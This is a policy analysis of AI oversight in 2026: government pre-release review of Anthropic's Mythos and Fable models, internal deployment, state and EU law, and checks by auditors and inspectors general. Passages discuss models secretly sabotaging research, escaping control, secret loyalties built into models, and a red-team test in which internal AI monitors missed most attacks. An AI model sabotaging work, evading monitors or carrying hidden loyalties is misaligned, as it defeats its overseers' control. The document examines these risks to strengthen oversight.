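Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon researchers' report thought the government had overreacted. People who hadn't seen the report couldn't judge for themselves. Some also suspected that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration's allies denied this.

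The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter dated June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The executive order uses the same phrase, but the framework for choosing such partners did not yet exist. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included giving the government its frontier models to test before release.

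Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had just disclaimed any power to require approval. The two statements are technically consistent, because the executive order limits only what its own section authorizes and leaves other powers, such as export controls, untouched. But this makes the voluntary review less voluntary than it looks, since a developer can legally decline to take part but knows that officials took a rival's best models off the market within hours.

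Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". This is a good standard for an overseer, regardless of who was right about Fable.

### The unclassified framework that nobody published

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Asked about its contents, the official said that just because things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ...". The next day, staff met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to go over the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

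Much of it leaked almost immediately. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.

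Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the limits on employees seem to apply to the developer's own staff. That would be a real check on internal deployment, which most proposals for governing AI have neglected. It could also mean that, for up to a month, officials can use a new model more freely than most of the people who built it. Whether this makes a seizure of power harder or easier depends on who reads the logs, and the leaks don't include that.

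Because the framework is unclassified, no official had to justify keeping it secret or set an end date for the secrecy, and nobody can challenge the secrecy before the classification appeals panel. However, nobody risks prison under the classification rules for leaking it, which may help explain why reporters learned so much within days. Congressional aides need no security clearance to read it, and the White House cannot cite classification as a reason to withhold it.

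The administration has not explained publicly why the framework has to be private. A defense would probably start with the security arrangements, since describing where the models are kept and how staff access them could help a thief. Developers who could read the definition might also tune a model to fall just outside it, but the companies with the most to gain from this have already seen the definition.

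In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers, especially those that publish their models' weights, worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

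In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations asked the president on September 9 to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but argued that it must disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also wanted Congress to have full access while it writes its own AI rules.

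The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News, and no later release appears to have been reported as of early December.

### From the accord to the auditors

On September 29 the administration announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies on how they police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised working with the industry rather than regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

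Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which are among the government's most eager users of AI. A president may well want someone who already knows the secrets to run such a group. But the June memorandum on national security AI directs those agencies to adopt the best models quickly, so Clayton now has to promote the use of AI, coordinate policy on it and press its developers to be careful.

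The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, so if the report is right, they now answer to one of the people who told their center to stop publishing.

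The Associated Press added on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the AP they feared the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer relationship with Trump might bring the center more attention and money. The center had no permanent director and a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

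Informal reporting is harder to oversee than a formal transfer. Moving an office requires a signed order and a budget change, and a committee can ask for records of both. If a tester telephones the White House before finishing a report, the drafts may be the only records the committee can request.

On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their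 work.

Good auditors could find things that a company's executives would prefer to hide, including signs of a secret loyalty if the auditors get deep enough access. But each company hires its own auditors, and none of the deadlines requires it to publish an audit. The auditors will also be checking the companies, and the accord's timetable doesn't assign any outsider to check what the government does with the models it receives.

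### Hickok's objections

Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, accepts the main reason for classifying the tests, which is that adversaries who knew exactly what was in them could work out which attacks the government can detect. She objects to how much else the secrecy covers. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Some of a developer's own engineers may not learn how their model did because they lack clearances. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

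Hickok is right about the text, but overseers have more options than it mentions. An executive order cannot repeal the Government Accountability Office's legal power to audit agencies for Congress, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA for test results under the reporting laws if the testing counts as an intelligence activity, which the agency might dispute. Hickok also wrote that nobody could obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. That is probably true of the classified tests. To withhold the framework, however, officials would have to find an exemption other than classification, such as the one for confidential business information, and defend it before a judge.

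Her strongest point is about which agency makes the decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, made a similar argument to Nolan, saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create such a system. But the civilian agencies are weak. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the NSA has experts with security clearances whom CAISSI could not afford to hire in large numbers. A sensible division would let the NSA run the secret tests while a civilian body made the decisions and answered for them in public.

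### Five questions about the review

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes judging the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The review does badly on this test, based on the public record, including the leaks.

| Question | What is publicly known | Mark |
|---|---|---|
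| What is covered? | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks; neither condition has a clear definition | Partial |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners; nothing about extensions or disagreements | Partial |
| Who gets access? | Officials and developers choose partners together; no published criteria or list | Fail |
| Who can appeal? | No known procedure, and the order creates no right to sue | Fail |
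| Who is told? | Participating companies; no required report to Congress or the public | Fail |

De Mooy wants developers to know before they finish training a model whether the government will want to review it. Under the leaked definition, even a company that attended the August meeting would have to guess. She also warns that testing one model at a time misses what groups of AI agents can do together.

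She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Officials could still stop the release if testers discovered something alarming on the 29th day, as long as they said what law allowed it. She says no one has settled when the period starts or what justifies extending it, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which spent two weeks in a restricted rollout before its public release on July 9.

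De Mooy calls the list of approved organizations perhaps the most consequential part of the process. About 100 had access when she wrote in August, and she saw the list as industrial policy without accountability. Early access to a model that is good at hacking lets a bank or power company fix its systems first, so leaving a company off the list could hurt it badly. Published criteria would make favoritism much easier to spot. The Brennan Center warns that some AI developers have donated large sums to Trump or Trump-related projects while seeking exemptions from regulation, though it doesn't show that donations have affected this review.

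Anthropic's experience in June shows why appeals need written reasons, since a company can hardly rebut evidence it has only heard described. De Mooy wants the government to explain its decision in writing, with narrow redactions for security, and to let the developer appeal to a different authority. She lists export controls among the fields that already offer such rights. Companies can appeal export-control decisions within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most of those decisions from ordinary court review, so export controls are a poor model for independent appeals.

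The last question has the easiest remedies. De Mooy proposes annual figures on the reviews and prompt public notice of any restriction. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. The annual figures seem unlikely to help an attacker.

All five questions concern the government's role as a regulator. An overseer looking for a seizure of power should also ask what officials may do with a model while they have it. Even a review with clear thresholds, fair appeals and punctual annual reports could let a few officials spend a month using the most capable hacking model in existence for their own purposes.

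### Is this evidence of a seizure of power?

The public record shows officials making important decisions about AI with very few outside checks, but it doesn't show anyone trying to gain or keep power by illegitimate means. Fear of hackers would explain a good deal of what happened, and so would haste and rivalry between the Commerce Department and national security officials. A government might also keep an unclassified document private simply because it dislikes criticism.

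Some evidence suggests there was no plot. Officials returned Fable 5 to the public within three weeks, whereas someone seeking exclusive access would have wanted to keep it off the market. Several agencies and competing companies took part in the review, so many people could have noticed something wrong. Anthropic published its objections on the day it received the directive, and the press had much of the framework's contents within days of its completion.

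This is only modestly reassuring, because the public couldn't see the evidence of misuse. If an official had used a model under review to break into a political opponent's email, the order, the leaked framework and the accord would read exactly as they do now.

Lutnick wrote that the work on Fable 5 under Anthropic's settlement was meant to ensure "alignment across the US Government", which most naturally means agreement among agencies. Bove understood it as making the model serve US interests, and reported that Anthropic would assign research teams to keep its models from conflicting with government priorities. This is harmless if it meant only fixing security holes, but Congress should know if officials also asked for changes to what the model refuses to do or whose orders it follows. Nothing published so far suggests that they did.

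Congress could settle much of this with a few specific requests. It could ask for the logs that the framework reportedly requires, which would show who used each model during its review. Comparing them with the testing plan would reveal any use outside the plan. A committee should also ask for the list of trusted partners, with the reason for choosing each one. It should ask what changes officials requested to each model before allowing its release, including any they requested by telephone.

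## Checking a developer that withholds dangerous capabilities

The federal review of new models starts when a developer plans a release. Until then, however long the developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders know mostly what the company chooses to tell them. Safety can be a good reason to say little, but an auditor still needs to know who uses the model inside the company.

### Why internal use matters

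In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the internal deployment of advanced AI largely lacks the rules it needs. They reason that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so developers have a strong incentive to use their best models for AI research. Better research produces a better model, which speeds up the research again, and the leading company pulls further ahead. That company also has less reason to sell access to its best model. They think developers will likely use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in service.

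They see two main dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could sabotage the research it is helping with. The company could also gain economic and political power so quickly and so far out of sight that it disrupts democratic institutions before anyone outside understands what has happened.

In April 2025 this was mostly a forecast, based on statements by company executives and a few facts, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies used their internal models with little scrutiny. This lack of evidence is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that anyone is misusing a model.

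They recommend written rules on who may use the strongest internal models and for what, with a technical team and an oversight board to enforce them. Before a company starts using such a model, it would describe the model's abilities and safeguards in a document for cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They address these proposals to the companies, which is a weakness if a company's leaders are the danger, because a chief executive may be able to choose the board's members. They suggest that companies could offer transparency in exchange for energy and government help with security. That might work, but it would give officials a stake in the company they are supposed to oversee.

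### What Anthropic withheld

The best public example so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. The company was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking the model's behavior before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had run such a check. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behavior emerged only after this check, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

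The lawyer Forrest (2026) recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that the public learned of Mythos from a leak, which *Fortune* reported at the end of March. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, six weeks after its staff had started using it. The company said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

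According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. The company could have released the model, or reversed its decision a week later, without breaking that policy.

Anthropic published a lot about a model it would not release. The system card runs to more than 240 pages, and the separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model might cause harm on its own initiative. The company removed passages from the public version that might help someone misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Many of the redactions have a footnote giving the reason, most often intellectual property. Technical employees can read the full text, and Anthropic promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate, which few government agencies do.

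Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that for software flaws nobody had repaired yet, the company published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a completely different code. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute it and confirm that Anthropic had the same information in April.

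The timing of the disclosures is more questionable. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, compares them with the safety policy then in force. The policy gave Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after "determining" that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If Anthropic made that determination on February 24, it published nearly two weeks late. But the policy set no deadline for the determination, so the post leaves open whether the company broke this rule. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke another rule, on publicly deployed models, by giving Mythos to its first partners weeks before publishing the analysis. Anthropic could reply that giving a model to a handful of partners isn't public deployment, a term the policy never defined.

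The author considered much of this nitpicking, except as a sign of whether the company can follow its own checklist. It matters more to an overseer, because a company can delay disclosure by putting off the decision that sets the deadline.

### Who received access, and who chose them

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations received access. The terms restricted all of them to cybersecurity work.

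| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted model |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| Some weeks before April 7 | Staff and the first partners |
| April 7 | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries |
| June 9 | The same partners, now with Mythos 5; the public gets Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards |
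| October 6 | Security teams that pass vetting for one of three levels of access, now with Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists, now with Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic chose the partners, and said from June that it was expanding access in consultation with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of its criteria. New members had to meet security requirements, and for most of them the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria are sensible, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the 150 organizations it added in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)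 reports that the *Financial Times* found that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Published accounts also disagree on the size of the original group, which Forrest puts at 20 and Anthropic at roughly 50.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access before there was a formal way to apply. OpenAI was similarly vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Axios concluded that the two companies had become a new center of power in the security industry because they could help decide which defenders got the best tools.

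Access has since become wider and more orderly. Security teams can now apply to a verification program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar one for life scientists. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. But Anthropic still does the vetting. In April it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Such a body would be better at judging who deserves access, because Anthropic earns money from granting it.

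### The defenders' head start and the insiders' advantage

The case for restricting Mythos rests mainly on what the partners found. By June they had used it to uncover more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's own early finds included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, criminals would have had it as soon as the people repairing the software. CyberScoop cited a joint report by three security organizations that concluded defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

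Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model found. While repairs are pending, the restricted program builds up a secret list of ways into other people's computers. The defensive work requires this list, but it would also be very useful to someone planning to seize power, so an auditor should ask who can read it as well as who can use the model.

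Anthropic's head start was bound to be temporary. In April, Nolan (2026) raised the possibility in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the real risks already existed. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had scored 61% on a hacking benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Each company ran its own set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's advantage over its closest rival had shrunk. Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3%.

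The partners gained commercially, since for months the security companies among them could use a tool that most of their competitors couldn't get. Anthropic gained too. Axios observed that selective access let the developers make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them in trusted hands.

Anthropic's own use of the model matters more than the partners' use for the danger that Stix and colleagues describe. The risk update reports that staff used Mythos Preview widely in research, model training and security, often as an agent working with little human involvement. Fable 5, the public version that followed, restricts some of the same work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes safeguards that detect requests for help developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 then either blocks the request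 or passes it to a weaker model.

Anthropic says the safeguard is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who may take fewer precautions. This is a real concern, and the company had raised it in a risk report four months earlier. But the safeguard also protects Anthropic's lead, and the system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". The main text of Anthropic's launch announcement describes the filters for hacking, biology and copying the model's abilities, but not this safeguard.

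In at least one case, a developer's staff can now use its best model to build better AI while its customers can't. The case is a mild one. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and outside testing by the evaluation group METR was consistent with that. The company also meant the filters to leave most AI research unaffected, and it gave the public a version of the model 15 weeks after its own staff first used Mythos Preview, which a developer trying to hoard its AI would not have done.

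On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right not to release Mythos Preview in April. It had less reason to keep its list of partners secret. Some partners may have feared that attackers would target them, but Anthropic could have published the number of partners in each industry and country, and shown the names to a legislative committee.

### What California makes a developer reveal

The law did not require Anthropic to publish most of what it disclosed about its internal use of Mythos. The most relevant statute is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

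These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model, with summaries of their risk assessments, before or when they deploy it. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a report on it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

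That exception is relevant to the weeks when Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview but the public had no system card. Assuming the model was large enough for the law to apply, the report was not yet due if the partners were mostly evaluating the model, but probably was due if they were mostly using it to secure their own software. The public record doesn't show which use was the main one.

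For internal models, California relies on confidential reporting. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state can pass reports of serious incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The clause that permits this doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, so a legislator may have to argue to see one.

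The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. An auditor can use these descriptions to decide where to look without knowing any secrets, and the missing text should still exist because the developer must keep the full version for five years. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

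These powers are useful, but lawmakers designed them for accidents, terrorism and AI that escapes control. A "catastrophic risk" under the law must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If an executive closely supervised a model while it broke into election computers, the incident would fit none of these categories. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity.

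The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access or changes to a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. If an employee secretly altered a model to make it loyal to one person, and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report it under this heading.

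The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest rules. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on the incidents it reviews, according to a California Legislature analysis. The reports will combine cases and omit names, so the public may learn that something went wrong but not which company was involved.

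### New York, the European Union and federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, which may help because financial regulators are used to examining companies that want to keep information private.

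The European Union has stronger powers on paper. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and seek access to its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

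A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to send the AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. They may publish only a summary, leaving out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The risks that every signatory must assess include large-scale manipulation, which is closer to a seizure of power than anything in California's definition. However, the list of risks doesn't mention a developer's own leaders.

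It is less clear how far the EU rules cover a model that never leaves the company. They mostly apply when a developer places a model on the European market. The Act's preamble suggests that a company's own model is exempt if the company uses it purely for internal work that isn't essential to serving customers and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial products would be hard to fit into that exception. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use. Regulators could argue for that reading, but a company would have good lawyers to argue against it.

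The EU AI Act's exclusion for national security depends on how a system is used. The Act covers the civilian uses of a chatbot that civilians and soldiers share, but not a version that only an army uses. Member states insisted on keeping control of national security, so the AI Office cannot oversee a model on a military network. Once a developer adapts a model exclusively for classified work, an overseer has to rely mainly on the national bodies that supervise armed forces and intelligence agencies.

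The US federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws without replacing them. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Forrest wrote at the end of June 2026 that there was still no overarching set of federal AI regulations, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden California's or New York's law by early December. An auditor should check this again before relying on either law, because a single federal statute could displace both.

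### What an auditor should ask

An auditor should begin by asking for a list of every capable model the company has, including unreleased and abandoned models, copies saved partway through training, and versions without safeguards. A model's product name is a poor guide to its capabilities. In Anthropic's benchmark table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% for hacking with its safeguards off, higher than the 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic restricted. A list of only the models with restricted names would have left out the higher-scoring model.

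Overseers can check the list against the company's records of its large training runs, because each run should have produced a model on the list. A claim that the company deleted a model deserves more suspicion. Barnett argues that proving no copies remain is prohibitively difficult. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a small cluster.

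The auditor then needs the names of everyone who can use these models without safeguards, with the reason for each person's access and the date it ends. The list should include executives, contractors and government officials as well as researchers. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. This rule works well against a lone thief, but less well against a chief executive, because both employees work for that person.

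Anthropic is unusually open about how little its published assessment covers here. The risk update covers harm that the AI might cause by itself and excludes intentional misuse. The company's security program is meant to stop most outside criminals and "unsophisticated" insiders. Anthropic doesn't claim that it stops employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anyone building a secret loyalty into a model would probably be in that group or have help from someone in it. An auditor therefore can't treat a favorable risk report as evidence that nobody inside is misusing the model.

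Knowing who has access to a model isn't enough to judge how much power they have, because someone who can run thousands of copies can do far more than someone with a single chat window. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, one copy running continuously for 30 days would produce about 130 million tokens, which would cost around $5,200 at Mythos 5.2's list price for output. An executive able to spend $10 million a month could keep roughly 1,900 copies running. This estimate leaves out the cost of what the copies read, but the company's own costs are probably below its list prices. An auditor should ask for computing use by person and by project, and follow up anything the company can't explain.

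The auditor should also find out who can edit a model's standing instructions, alter its training data, switch off a filter or exempt a user from it, and whether a second person has to approve. The records should show what changed, when, and who authorized it. Anthropic altered Fable 5's safeguard on AI development within two days of launch and noted the change in the system card's public list of changes. It should keep a similar list for its internal models, which could be confidential. It could also publish a hash of that list every week, as it did for the software flaws, so that nobody could alter past entries undetected.

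All of this depends on what the company logs. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check the work its models do for "most internal users". The monitors check all of some kinds of work and small samples of others, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. A METR employee who spent three weeks trying to defeat part of this system found that the monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic designed the monitors to catch AI that misbehaves, and a model that faithfully carries out an executive's illegal order might not look like it is misbehaving. An auditor should ask which internal users the monitors don't cover, and why.

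How long the company keeps its logs matters as much as what is in them. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' Mythos conversations for 30 days and records which of its employees look at them. Some vetted security customers who already had zero data retention can continue with it for Mythos 5.2 until a new monitoring system is ready, which leaves an investigator none of their conversations to read. Even 30 days is short for an investigation that may begin months after the event. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the conversations on schedule but keep, for five years, a basic record of who used which model, when and with how much computing.

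An auditor can test the whole arrangement by choosing a senior executive and a recent week at random, then asking for a record of everything that person did with the company's models, including which versions they used, how much computing power they controlled and what changes they approved. If the company can't produce the record, its own staff could not have noticed misuse either.

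## Giving overseers access without spreading the secret

Records of who used a model, and for what, help only if someone independent can read them. Those who hold the records often object that every extra reader is another possible leak. An overseer can meet this objection by working through a body that has kept secrets well in the past, or by using technical methods that let an inspector check a fact without taking the secret with them. Either way, it matters a great deal who can cut off access, because someone plotting to seize power would want to cut it off early.

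### Committees of Congress

The intelligence and armed services committees can see more of the government's secret AI work than almost any other American body outside the executive branch. Members and cleared aides read the most sensitive documents in guarded rooms, and agencies sometimes refuse to let the papers leave their own buildings. A committee that knows what to ask for could read a military model's instructions, its usage logs and the legal opinions behind both. Legislators who hear about a program only in a Gang of Eight briefing learn much less, because they mostly have to work without staff.

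The president cannot dismiss a congressional committee, but the executive branch holds the documents and decides which aides get clearances. The committee's majority also decides most of what it investigates. Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) notes that Democrats won both on November 3, so the president's opponents will choose the hearings from January 2027. They will probably ask harder questions about secret AI, but they could lose control again at the next election.

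### Inspectors general

An inspector general can examine a secret program without the secret leaving the agency. The office has its own cleared investigators, a legal right to the agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from contractors, including AI companies. On paper, nobody is better placed to look for misuse of a classified model.

However, the president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed a large group of them, including the Pentagon's, without notice, citing "changing priorities" in a two-sentence email. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 17 dismissals that day and at least 21 by March 2026. *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig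 and colleagues, 2025) counts 15 in the president's first week, out of 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then serving. The closest precedent is from 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed every presidentially appointed inspector general, then rehired five after protests from both parties.

Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in 2025 sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law. She still refused to reinstate them, partly because he could lawfully dismiss them again after 30 days' notice. The case was still open in July 2026. So even a president who obeys the law can remove an inspector general with a month's notice, which may be just enough time to tell Congress what the office has found.

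Some inspectors general were dismissed soon after reporting awkward findings. The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development lost his job a day after warning that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined checks on humanitarian aid. The acting inspector general at the Education Department lost hers less than two weeks after telling Congress that the department was withholding records. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but other inspectors general have probably noticed it.

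Pasternak also objects to the replacements. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general for the intelligence community in October 2025, had been a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, who was then Director of National Intelligence and has since left. He had also been acting head of the office that handled her agency's classification reviews and the documents it produced for Congress. Fox's experience could help him find things, but a complaint that officials had wrongly classified an AI program might involve his old office.

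An agency can also obstruct an inspector general without dismissing anyone. In March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the department had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases, one of them for counterintelligence. He wrote that the restrictions were impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. Cuffari was not an obvious opponent of the administration. Dorgelo and colleagues point out that Trump kept him on, although a panel of other inspectors general had found in 2024 that he had abused his authority.

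The law lets the Director of National Intelligence block an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but the Director must give the intelligence committees written reasons within seven days. A committee that receives such a letter about an AI program should treat it as urgent.

The offices have also shrunk. The Pentagon inspector general's staff fell from 1,874 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026, according to Pasternak. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. If an inspector general reports finding nothing wrong with a secret AI system, overseers should ask which databases the office could open.

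### British and Dutch oversight

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), members routinely see highly classified material and are subject to a section of the Official Secrets Act. That section makes it a crime to disclose intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm.

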